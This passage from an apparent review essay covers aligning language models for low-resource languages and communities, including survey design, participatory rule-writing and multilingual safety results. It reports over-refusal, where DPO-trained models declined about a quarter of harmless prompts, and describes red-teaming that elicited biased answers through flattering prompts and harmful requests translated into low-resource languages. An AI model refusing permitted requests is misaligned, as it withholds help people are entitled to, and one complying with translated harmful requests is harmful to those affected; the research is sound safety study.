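$$\text{margin} = z \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. With 205 people and a share near one half, the margin is about 7 percentage points. The team had aimed for 385 people, which would have brought it down to 5. They reported their results at 85% confidence instead, where z is 1.44 and the margin for 205 people is also about 5.

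For most of the 40 values, that is precise enough. Respect for elders had 97.4% support and hospitality 93.8%, and no plausible sampling error would take either below half. Equality (52.5%) and justice (52.7%) are too close to half to call even at 85% confidence, and belonging and spirituality are also too close to call at 95%.

But the formula assumes a random sample, and these respondents were volunteers who found an online survey. Of the 205 volunteers, 162 were Sinhalese and 3 were Burghers, a small community of partly European descent. The other 40 were Tamils, Muslims and everyone else. A value that nearly all Tamils held and most Sinhalese did not would have failed the cut, even with ten times as many volunteers in the same proportions.

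Some of the results seem to reflect faults in the questions more than respondents' opinions. Only 7.9% of respondents endorsed opposition to corruption and 10.7% endorsed democracy. In a pilot, the team noticed that many people rated "political freedom" as unimportant when they saw only the term but supported it when they read a scenario. With different wording, several of the 11 rejected values might have been accepted.

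The keyword list that guided the tagging still includes eight of the rejected values. One of them, Peace, had only 31.6% support, yet one of the published benchmark questions is labeled with it.

A more basic problem, which even a perfect sample of 20,000 people would not fix, is that little of the training data comes from the respondents. They determined which of 51 values to keep, which amounts to 51 yes-or-no decisions, and they never compared two answers. All the detail about how values such as modesty or respect for authority should apply in particular situations came from news reports and GPT-5-Mini. Writing more scenarios therefore adds more material about Sri Lanka generated by the model, but no more input from people who live there.

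### What 203 direct judgements can do

The PlurVA shared task, a 2026 competition, allows a rough comparison between model-written scenarios and direct judgements. Teams had to build one system to make value judgements for China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, describe an entry that used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They had 790 Chinese training questions, 366 Indonesian and 203 Sinhala. The 203 Sinhala training questions and 797 test questions come from LKValues and add up to the 1,000 in its benchmark.

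Their system answered 91.6% of the Sinhala test questions correctly, while the best model fine-tuned on the LKValues scenarios reached 84.1% on the full benchmark. The two used different base models and prompts, and training on 203 questions from the same benchmark also teaches a model how the benchmark's writers phrase wrong statements. Even so, a few hundred judgements in the form the model will need seem more useful than a very large number of model-written explanations. In a separate experiment, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke added model-written explanations to their training data, and average accuracy across the three countries fell from 77.6% to 75.9%.

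They split each of the 203 questions into two, with a yes-or-no answer for each statement. Training one set of added weights on data from all three countries, instead of a separate set for each, raised Sinhala accuracy from 83.4% to 87.3%, which supports the idea that one group's data can improve a model for another. They then used their knowledge as native speakers to adapt 85 school examination questions by hand, which brought accuracy to 89.0%. The rest of the gain came from changing how confident the model had to be before it accepted a statement.

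The Indonesian data shows the value of keeping disagreement in the training data. Five people answered each question, and on 72 of the 366 questions no single answer won. Training on the majority answer gave 65.1% accuracy. Training on all five votes as separate examples raised accuracy to 68.9% and required no extra human judging.

### Learning from single labels

Preference pairs are awkward to collect. When a forum moderator marks a post as abusive, the result is a judgement about one text, with nothing to compare it to. DPO can't use such a label, but Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, can. It takes its name from two psychologists who showed that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Leaving out two constants that weight good and bad examples, the value that training tries to increase is

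$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\left(\beta \, (r - z_0)\right) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \sigma\left(\beta \, (z_0 - r)\right) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

Here r is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began, as in DPO, and σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. The reference point z₀ measures how much the model has changed overall. Training pushes r above z₀ for good answers and below it for bad ones, so the answers don't need to be paired.

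In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. They took harmful and harmless texts from a local forum and from Reddit and turned them into prompts for SEA-Lion, a model for Southeast Asian languages. For harmful prompts, the good answer was a refusal written by GPT-4o, and the bad answer was SEA-Lion's original response. Harmless prompts had only a good answer, so DPO could not use them. The table shows results after training on 25,000 samples, half of them harmless. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model declined.

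| Training | Unsafe-response rate | Refusals of harmful prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on pairs only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. Adding DPO made the model refuse almost a quarter of harmless prompts, while adding KTO did not. But when the team restricted KTO to the paired data, the model over-refused even more than it did with DPO. KTO's benefit came from the harmless examples, which it can use even though they are unpaired. A community with little time to spare should therefore label some ordinary requests as well as dangerous ones.

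Lim and colleagues report a 99% reduction in toxicity, and the review by Lemofouet and colleagues repeats the figure. But in the results, the unsafe-response rate fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%, and the figure above 99% was the refusal rate. The unsafe-response and refusal rates add to more than 100%, so the automatic classifier must have marked many refusals as unsafe, perhaps because they repeated an offensive term. The real rate of harmful answers may well be below 8.7%.

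### Filtering and adapting English data

When a group has supplied hardly any judgements, developers can try to be more selective about translated ones. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study of Hindi as evidence that quality matters more than scale, because 40,000 filtered examples matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones. The original result is narrower. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 405B to translate English training examples into Hindi, leaving code, formulas and web links unchanged. Another model graded the translations, and the team kept only those with full marks for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format.

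A small Hindi model trained on 40,000 of these examples did better than one trained on 200,000 unfiltered examples on open-ended questions, instruction-following and conversation, but worse on mathematics (40.8% against 43.4%). The examples were answers for supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs, and the team added them to 200,000 examples in English. When the Hindi came from Google Translate, the model trained on the larger unfiltered set did better on three of the four tests. After a further round of DPO, filtered and unfiltered data gave similar results overall, and Paul and colleagues concluded that noisy data does not necessarily do harm. Filtering therefore reduces the computing needed for training, but none of the tests measured safety or values.

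Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, went further and built a safety dataset for eight languages without collecting any judgements from their speakers. They used it to train a guard model. The procedure has four stages:

1. A language model separates English examples that refer to a particular culture from those that would be the same anywhere, such as a question about how to rob a house.
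2. Another model rewrites the cultural examples for the target culture, changing names, foods, festivals and so on. A request for jokes about Jews becomes, for India, a request for jokes about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. Four models then vote on whether each new version is safe.
3. Google Translate turns the English text into the target language.
4. The team translates each example back into English and discards it if its safety label has changed. A model also grades the translation.

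The resulting dataset had 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English. An earlier guard model trained on English data averaged 64.2 out of 100 across several safety tests. Training on plain translations raised this to 81.7, and adding the cultural rewriting raised it to 82.8. Nearly all of the improvement came from simply having data in the right languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe validation by native speakers as part of the pipeline, but Joshi and colleagues mention only a manual check of a small subset.

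Cultural rewriting may yield only a small gain because of how the team filters the results. After the vote in the second stage, the team keeps a rewritten example only if it has the same safety label as the English original. This catches mistakes, but it also removes every case in which something harmless in one culture is offensive in another. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of harm categories may also miss harms specific to a culture. The pipeline is cheap and effective for shared protections, but it filters out the examples that matter most for local norms.

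### How many examples are enough

The number of examples needed depends first on whether the model already has the right answer in another language. If it does, the examples only have to connect the two languages. Multilingual reward gap optimisation needed 100 English safety pairs and their translations, and Lemofouet and colleagues describe a guard model, ConsistentGuard, that outperformed larger classifiers after training on 1,000 samples.

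If the model doesn't have the answer, the number of examples it needs depends on how closely the group's norms are related to one another. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on roughly 1,050 questions from American opinion surveys. On new survey questions, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. The training carried over only between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions. Open-ended answers were harder to match. Training on about 870 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess the most popular replies, reduced the distance on new questions only from 0.74 to 0.67, on a different scale where 1 means no overlap. The model also lost some of its creative ability, so training on a narrow sample can cause damage that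 doesn't show up in tests on the same kind of question.

A developer needs enough people as well as enough questions, and how many people depends on how divided the group is. If opinion on a norm were evenly split, 12 randomly chosen people would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of all endorsing it, so a dozen people who all agree can be enough to establish majority support. A developer would need about 1,500 people to be confident that a value with 52.5% support has a majority. Separate answers for Sinhalese, Tamils and Muslims require a large enough sample of each group.

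All of these calculations assume that the survey included the right questions. A model can infer a group's views on parliament from its views on the courts, but however many answers it has about either, it won't learn that "banana" can be an insult. To teach it that, a developer needs at least one example from someone who knows the insult, and has to give such people a way to raise things the survey's designers had never heard of.

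## The view that the community should write the norms and control the data

Supporters of participatory data collection want community members to choose the questions as well as answer them, because members are familiar with many harms that outsiders have never encountered. They also want the community to decide who may use the data and for what, more for the sake of fairness than accuracy.

Bias tests written by outsiders can miss prejudices specific to a community. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an Arabic test and a multilingual one that researchers made by translating American stereotypes. A model could do well on such a test and still repeat an insult that only an Arabic speaker would recognise. Most of the studies in the survey don't record which cultural details the researchers considered, so readers can't check whether the tests suit the culture.

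Outsiders may also underestimate a harm they do know about. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research in which members of a stereotyped group rated a conversation as more harmful than other people did. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes tests across 11 cultures on subjects such as migration, religion and corruption. Several small and medium-sized models looked safe on standard toxicity measures, but local annotators judged some of the models' answers insensitive or harmful.

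The argument for community control starts with the history of these languages. Many have little digital text because colonial languages took over government, courts and schools (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024, *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*). A company that now records them without consent, and keeps the profits, takes from the same people again. There is also a practical risk that people who get nothing back may refuse to take part next time (Hirmer, Leonard and colleagues, 2021, *Building Representative Corpora from Illiterate Communities*).

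Smart and colleagues, seven of whom work at Google, also question whether every community wants a chatbot. Some might prefer cheaper internet access or fonts that include their language's characters, and some do not want outsiders to digitise their language at all.

### How speakers of Puno Quechua recorded their language

About 465,000 people speak Puno Quechua, in the Puno region of Peru. Schools there teach almost entirely in Spanish, so most speakers can't read or write their own language, and a chatbot that needs typed text is no use to them in it. Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues (2026), in *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua*, describe a campaign to record the language and train speech recognition for it. The work had four phases:

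1. **Planning.** The team identified the variety by its code in the international standard for language names, formed partnerships with a university in Puno and a local community called Illariy Ch'aska, and assessed what the community needed.
2. **Preparation.** They chose a licence, prepared sentences and questions about farming, healthcare and technology, and adapted Common Voice, Mozilla's platform for donated speech, to Puno Quechua.
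3. **Collection.** Volunteers read aloud, spoke freely, listened to recordings or wrote, depending on their skills. Community members led the checking.
4. **Deployment.** The team released the data openly, gave participants certificates and vouchers, and assessed the project's impact.

The campaign ran in January and February 2026. Of the 396 people who registered, 151 contributed and 31 completed the whole campaign. With earlier releases, the collection came to 66 hours of speech. People had transcribed and checked 36 of them, and a speech model had transcribed the other 30. People had checked only about 15% of the spontaneous speech because so few speakers write the language.

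The models trained on the recordings worked. The best one got about 3% of words wrong in spontaneous speech, although that test used only 16 minutes of audio. On recordings from radio and social media, it got 27% wrong. A much larger model from outside the project got 24% wrong on the same recordings, but it needs about 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the Puno model needs about 2 and can run on ordinary hardware.

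### From recordings to judgements

All of this is speech data. A recording of a farmer describing a sick animal can teach a model to recognise the words, but it doesn't show which of two replies the farmer would prefer or when a model should refuse to answer.

To collect preference data, the project would have to gather the questions that speakers would ask a model and produce at least two answers to each in Puno Quechua, good enough to compare. It would need to play the answers aloud, because most speakers couldn't read them, and have several people choose between them and explain why. The speech recognition software could transcribe the questions and the reasons. The project should also ask for consent again, because someone who agreed to help software recognise their voice hasn't agreed to help decide what a chatbot may say.

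Collecting judgements by interview introduces errors that a written form doesn't. Hirmer and colleagues list several from field research. People remember the first and last items they hear better than those in the middle, so a project that plays several answers aloud should vary their order. Participants may also say what they think will please the interviewer, particularly if they hope the project will benefit the community. In Nepal, participants told male interviewers less about subjects such as sex and contraception, where it matters a great deal whether a model answers or refuses.

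Local interviewers would solve some of these problems. In Uganda, for example, *omunyoro* means "husband" among the Toro but "a member of the tribe" among the neighbouring Bunyoro, and an outsider could easily confuse the two meanings. But it can be harder to admit an unpopular opinion to a neighbour than to a stranger, so a project may need both local and outside interviewers.

The community also has to decide whose variety of the language to use. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig et al., 2026) describes how people come to treat one variety of a language as more correct than the rest. Speakers of Standard Quechua, for instance, may seem more educated but less indigenous than speakers of local varieties. Earlier speech projects often pooled several kinds of Quechua under one label, even though speakers of some can't understand speakers of others. Huaman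 and colleagues avoided this by working on a single variety.

National projects may find it harder to give communities control over norms and data. Several governments are building their own models to depend less on foreign companies, and Smith and colleagues warn that these programmes could replace the dominance of English with the dominance of one official variety. A village whose speech differs from the national standard would gain little from the change.

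### Letting a group decide what makes an answer good

Before people can compare two answers, someone has to decide what makes one better. Developers usually choose broad qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) instead asked two groups to work out the qualities that mattered for a chatbot teaching history to high-school students in India. One group had 11 MIT students, all American citizens, and the other had 15 professionals in India.

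Participants first practised on an unrelated subject, so that the researchers' examples would not influence them. They then talked to the chatbot about any historical topic they liked. The MIT students asked about the American South and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, while the Indian group asked about colonial rule and Kashmir. Next, they labelled the values they saw in the chatbot's answers and sorted the labels into clusters. Finally, each group met to agree on a list of qualities, with definitions and examples.

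The labels would have been misleading without the discussion. Both groups often wrote "bias", but the MIT students mostly meant race and cultural framing, while the Indian participants meant religion and colonialism. The MIT group's final list had six qualities and the Indian group's had 11. Only the Indian group wanted the chatbot to challenge questions based on a false premise. Its list also included the school of historical thought behind an answer, which a teacher might want to change so that students could see the same facts interpreted differently.

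Some of the difference between the lists may not be cultural. The six MIT students met in person, while the 12 Indian participants met on a video call and lost time to technical problems. Neither group was a representative sample.

A list of qualities also needs further work to become preference data. Two people may agree that a history tutor should include different perspectives on colonial rule but disagree about which of two answers does it better. Soni and colleagues did not train a model, but they suggest that developers could turn the list into training data by using its definitions and examples to instruct annotators or a model judge.

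*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) went further and produced rules. The Google DeepMind study involved 44 people in the United States from four groups: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Experts on online abuse first listed the kinds of harmful language each group faces, and a language model generated sample conversations on those themes. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's answers were, discussed them in video calls and rated them again. The researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and experts checked the wording.

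Such a discussion can identify problems that a filter for toxic language would miss. In one sample, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship and mentions having worked as a software engineer for five years. The chatbot replies that the user no longer counts as underprivileged. A participant worried that this answer could discourage someone from applying to university.

Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with those that developers had published for three models of the time, Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the share of each set of rules that dealt with each topic.

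| Topic | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Impartiality | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpfulness | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humility | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Human rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |

The participants put much more weight on balance and context than the developers did. This doesn't show that they cared less about harm, because the researchers had chosen ambiguous conversations and left out the most toxic ones, partly to spare people from reading them. Someone who never sees a chatbot explain how to build a weapon has little reason to propose a rule against it. So the table is better evidence of what the developers had missed than of what the participants would have removed.

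Critics of participatory projects often complain that the participation is only for show, and Bergman and colleagues partly concede this. Their participants did not talk to the chatbot, propose rules or control what the study produced. The team also did not train a model on the rules, so it is unknown whether those rules would work better than a developer's.

The cost of participants' time is a weaker objection. Each person received $150, or $6,600 for all 44, which is very little for a company that trains language models. The experts, moderators and researchers must have cost more, and someone would have to repeat the work for each new community.

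### From public rules to a trained model

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a model in 2023 on rules from the public. In the method they used, developers usually write a set of principles, called a constitution, and a model applies them to choose between pairs of answers. Those choices then serve as preference data. A community that could not compare tens of thousands of answers itself could still write the principles the model uses to compare them.

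The team recruited 1,002 adults, chosen to match the American population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, such as "The AI should work to help us with information in an honest manner", and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and rules that a model could not be trained to follow, which left 275 statements.

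To choose among these, the team grouped participants by how they had voted and gave each statement a score:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The formula multiplies the estimated probabilities that a member of each group g agrees with statement s. Polis's method found two groups. If 90% of one and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. With 95% and 40%, the score is 0.38. That statement would fail even if the first group were twice as large as the second, so that 77% of all participants agreed with it.

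The score prevents a large group from overruling another large group, but it does little to protect a small community. Suppose ten of the 1,002 participants spoke the same minority language and voted like everyone else on most subjects. The software would place them in one of the two groups, where ten objections would barely change the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. A community could avoid this by running its own vote, although its members might disagree among themselves.

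The team rewrote the winning statements as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities.

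The two models scored almost the same in mathematics and general knowledge. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. But the rest of the training was the same, so the differences very probably came from the constitutions.

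The study by Huang and colleagues is the clearest evidence that a group outside a company can write norms and change how a model behaves. The participants were Americans writing in English, and the team screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. In many places the filter would exclude most of the community, and the researchers recommend spending more time on education and discussion in those places.

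The method also needs a model that can identify which answers in the community's language follow the constitution, but the reward models that Ghosal and colleagues tested were often close to chance in Bodo and Santali.

Speakers can get around that weakness by judging or writing the answers themselves. Banerjee and colleagues report a project that fine-tuned models on preferences collected from annotators in each culture. The models gave substantially fewer culturally harmful answers, with no loss in their ability to answer questions. Local people supplied the judgements, but doing so does not by itself let them decide how a developer uses the data.

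Aya, a project that Cohere's research lab launched in 2023, used volunteers to build a much larger dataset. About 3,000 people in 119 countries wrote or edited around 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages, which the lab used to train a multilingual model. But the volunteers mostly supplied example answers for supervised fine-tuning, not comparisons between answers, and a model can learn more from the data about how to respond in Yoruba or Malagasy than about which harms matter to the people who speak them.

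### Searching for stereotypes in nine countries

People can also help by finding where existing models fail. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, organised a red-teaming challenge, in which participants look for prompts that produce bad answers. Over 350 people from nine Asian countries tested four models in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The models included versions of Claude and Llama, and SEA-LION, which Singapore developed for Southeast Asian languages.

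According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, experts from each country first met in online workshops to choose the three kinds of bias that concerned them most, rather than being given a universal list of stereotypes. India added caste to the standard categories, and South Korea added physical appearance. The organisers also consulted participants' countries about where to draw the line between harmful and acceptable answers, and trained annotators to apply it.

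For the main event, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology spent half a day writing prompts as ordinary users might, without trying to trick the models. They obtained 1,335 biased answers, 86% of them with a single prompt. Flattering questions worked particularly well. For instance, when asked which South Korean province had the prettiest people, a model might simply name one.

About 69% of the biased answers came from prompts in regional languages and 31% from prompts in English. IMDA treats this as a sign that protections are weaker outside English, but the figures don't measure how often prompts in each group produced biased answers. If participants wrote 69% of their prompts in regional languages, the rate of biased answers would have been the same for both groups. IMDA also says that participants' language skills affected the split.

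The challenge also defined each country's language narrowly. Participants from India tested English and Hindi, those from Indonesia English and Indonesian, and those from China English and Chinese. Speakers of Tamil or Javanese could contribute only through another language, the problem Smith and colleagues warn about in national projects. IMDA reports that an Indian government body plans a similar exercise in languages beyond Hindi.

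Most of the prompts in the main event came from professionals. The six participants from Japan, for example, came from universities, a research institute and AI organisations, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). Experts can describe a stereotype well, but they may miss insults used only among teenagers or farm workers.

Wider recruitment would burden the people it is supposed to protect. Someone who searches for stereotypes of their own group has to read a lot of insults about it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* cites research in which participants found the work taxing and felt it was testing them instead of the AI. A project that needs members of a stigmatised group should pay them properly and let them stop whenever they want.

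IMDA does not report anyone retraining a model on the results. It planned to use them to build benchmarks, which can put pressure on developers but can't force them to act. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that other governments could reuse the method, but several of these researchers worked for the organisers, so this is not an independent assessment. IMDA says that human testing and annotation take so many resources that it is looking for ways to automate them. A second challenge in 2026 brought together people from 14 countries, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), but they looked for leaks of private data instead of stereotypes.

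### Who may use the data

A community can run every stage of a collection and still lose control when it publishes the result. Huaman and colleagues released the Puno Quechua recordings under CC0, a waiver of the owners' rights. Anyone may copy the recordings, sell them or train a model on them without paying, asking permission or giving credit. The volunteers, who received a certificate and perhaps a voucher, could end up paying a company for a product that uses their voices.

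Smart and colleagues write that open source does not mean that a community owns the data. Smith and colleagues add that a model that imitates a small community well can help outsiders pose as its members to spread misinformation or monitor what people say. They give the example of Russian online accounts that pretended to be Black people.

The Māori of New Zealand have developed the best-known alternative, Māori data sovereignty. As Smart and colleagues explain it, this principle requires anyone who uses Māori data to follow Māori standards and laws. The network Te Mana Raraunga campaigns for it.

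Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has put similar ideas into practice. It asked speakers to record te reo Māori, the Māori language, and used the recordings to build its own speech recognition. Its licence for the recordings is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Outsiders need permission to use them, and the use has to benefit Māori. Speakers who distrust technology companies may be more willing to contribute on these terms, because they know who will decide how their recordings are used.

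Masakhane, whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu, is a network of people working on African languages, often with researchers from elsewhere. It aims to have Africans lead the research. Its members can control which problems they study and what they build, even when the resulting data is open.

There is also a good case for open release, especially for a small language that few companies would pay to support. Huaman and colleagues point out that Siminchik, one of the largest collections of Quechua speech in the research literature, never became openly available, so other researchers couldn't build on it. With CC0, a student in Puno can improve the speech models without asking permission. Someone also has to enforce a restricted licence. It is hard to prove that a company has trained on a particular recording, and few communities can afford the lawyers to try.

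A community can license different kinds of data differently. A list of local insults protects people only if outside developers can train their models on it to respond properly, so the community has a strong reason to publish it. Recordings of family stories or ceremonies offer no such protection, and the community may reasonably keep them to itself. It needs to decide before the first release, because it can't take back data that others have already copied.

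## The view that alignment must begin in pretraining

Translation, small samples and community-written rules are all ways to change a model after pretraining. Lucas and colleagues argue that this is too late for a language that barely appears in the pretraining data. Preference training makes some of the answers a model can already generate more likely than others. If the model hasn't learned what a Hausa insult means, all its answers about the insult will be poor, and training it to prefer some of them won't teach it the meaning.

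The reward model has the same weakness, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model too. If it can't process Hausa, it can't distinguish a safe Hausa answer from a dangerous one. A reward model that scores the safe answer higher only half the time rewards dangerous answers just as often, and more computing power only adds more training on noise. Lucas and colleagues call this the pretraining bottleneck.

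In *The Culture Funnel: You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about culture. Much work on cultural alignment uses prompts or light training to draw out knowledge that researchers assume the model already has. Sahu and colleagues think this assumption is often wrong.

*All Languages Matter* (2023) also gave early support to this view. It compared two open chatbots and found that Vicuna was safer in English but Llama-2-Chat was safer in other languages. The study attributed Llama-2-Chat's advantage in those languages to its stronger pretrained model. But the two chatbots were also trained differently after pretraining, so the comparison can't show which stage made the difference.

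Lucas and colleagues helpfully list three results that would prove them wrong:

- a reward model trained only on high-resource languages does just as well in low-resource ones
- ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback matches the gains they credit to pretraining
- better tokenisation, which is how a model splits text into pieces, closes the gap in reward-model accuracy by itself

### How GPT-4 answered harmful requests

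Most of the numbers behind the argument come from Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*. They machine-translated a set of harmful English prompts, gave them to GPT-4 and translated its answers back into English. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into three categories. An answer was harmful if it went along with the request, harmless if it refused, and irrelevant if it was nonsense or missed the point. From these they calculated two rates:

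$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}} \qquad \text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all answers}}$$

In nine high-resource languages, from Chinese to Turkish, the harmful rate was between 0% and 2% and the following rate was between 98% and 100%. Results were much worse in the low-resource languages.

| Language | Harmful rate | Following rate |
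|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 38% | 72% |
| Javanese | 34% | 79% |
| Hausa | 32% | 76% |
| Maori | 32% | 74% |
| Kamba | 28% | 65% |
| Luo | 28% | 75% |
| Urdu | 27% | 72% |
| Armenian | 26% | 82% |
| Halh Mongolian | 25% | 72% |

The paper's text gives 35% and 80% for low-resource languages, and Lucas and colleagues repeat both figures, but the rows above average 30% and 74%. Lucas and colleagues also give 1% as the rate for English, but this test didn't include English. The 1% is the rate for the other high-resource languages.

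The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, so it overstates how often an attacker would succeed. In Igbo, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to about 27% of all prompts (38% of the 72% that got a relevant answer), which is still far too many.

Lucas and colleagues use the low following rate as evidence that models refuse innocent questions in low-resource languages. But Shen and colleagues tested only harmful prompts and counted a refusal as following the instruction, so a low following rate means that GPT-4 often misunderstood the prompt or that the translation software had garbled it.

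### How much alignment training helped

GPT-4's training is secret, so Shen and colleagues used Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to find out where the gap begins. They translated an English safety dataset into five high-resource and five low-resource languages, then fine-tuned the model on example answers in all ten. They also trained a reward model on the translated preference pairs and used it for reinforcement learning. For comparison, they tested Meta's own aligned chat version of Llama 2. The table shows the rates of harmful responses.

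| Training | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuning on translated answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before alignment, the model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages. Every kind of alignment training helped the high-resource languages more. Meta's version cut the harmful rate by 42 points in high-resource languages and 23 in low-resource ones. (The paper prints slightly larger reductions for the high-resource group, which don't match its own before-and-after figures.) Meta's version also raised the following rate from 33.0% to 90.8% in high-resource languages, but only from 24.8% to 36.8% in low-resource ones.

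Shen and colleagues used the same safety examples in every language and still found a gap between high- and low-resource languages, so a shortage of examples in the low-resource languages does not explain it. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language did not help even in that language. They concluded that the cause probably lies in pretraining, where the model saw little text in these languages.

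Poor translation is another possible cause. Shen and colleagues used a fairly small translation model, which probably made more mistakes in Kamba than in Spanish, so the low-resource examples may have been equal in number but worse in quality. They acknowledge that translation errors may have affected their measurements.

The researchers also tested the remedy proposed in this argument by applying the same fine-tuning to a version of Llama 2 that had been further pretrained on multilingual text. The rate of harmful responses fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in high-resource ones. Both fell by 2.4 points, so the gap stayed the same. More pretraining in the right languages might do better, but this is the paper's only direct test of pretraining, and it gives the argument little support.

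Later results are also hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck. Multilingual reward gap optimisation made Llama 3.1 much safer in Swahili. Llama 3.1 had been pretrained on far more text than Llama 2, which may have made this improvement possible, but the method required no new pretraining for Swahili.

### Where the reward-model figure comes from

Lucas and colleagues rely heavily on the claim that reward models are right only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than chance. The figure comes from a reward model that Shen and colleagues trained on translated pairs, which chose the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. A technique meant to strengthen the model raised these rates to 65.9% and 49.9%.

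That result comes from one reward model, trained on machine translations. It was poor in every language, since 63% isn't much better than chance either. Reinforcement learning with its scores pushed the fine-tuned model's harmful rate back up even in high-resource languages, from 57.4% to 66.0%.

Lucas and colleagues use the figure to argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because accuracy stays at chance "regardless of model scale", but results from a single reward model can't show that. They also cite *M-RewardBench*, but it has no low-resource languages, so nobody can use it to run the first test on their list. They acknowledge that the figure comes mainly from Shen and colleagues and needs replication.

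In a partial replication, open reward models did about as badly in Bodo and Santali, but well-chosen examples in the prompt made them more accurate. So the weakness is real, but some of it goes away without new pretraining.

### Where the claimed harm reduction comes from

Lucas and colleagues recommend a method called safety context distillation, which they say reduces harm by 78% to 89% when developers build it into pretraining. They cite Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, who trained a 13-billion-parameter model partly on the volunteers' data from the Aya project. But Üstün and colleagues applied the method during fine-tuning. It worked like this:

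1. They wrote a short instruction telling the model to check whether a request was harmful and, if so, to explain that it wouldn't help. They translated the instruction into each language.
2. An early version of Aya answered harmful prompts with this instruction in front of them. It usually refused, in the language of the prompt.
3. They removed the instruction and paired each original prompt with the refusal.
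4. They added these pairs to the fine-tuning data, where they made up 3% of the mixture. The model learned to refuse without needing the instruction.

The training set had 1,360 prompts per language. On 120 new prompts per language, annotators found that the share of harmful answers fell from about 90% to between 4% and 11%. The annotators covered English, Arabic and Hindi, all of which Üstün and colleagues class as higher-resourced. Lucas and colleagues list 78% as the result for low-resource languages, but that figure seems to be for Hindi, where the harmful share fell to 11%.

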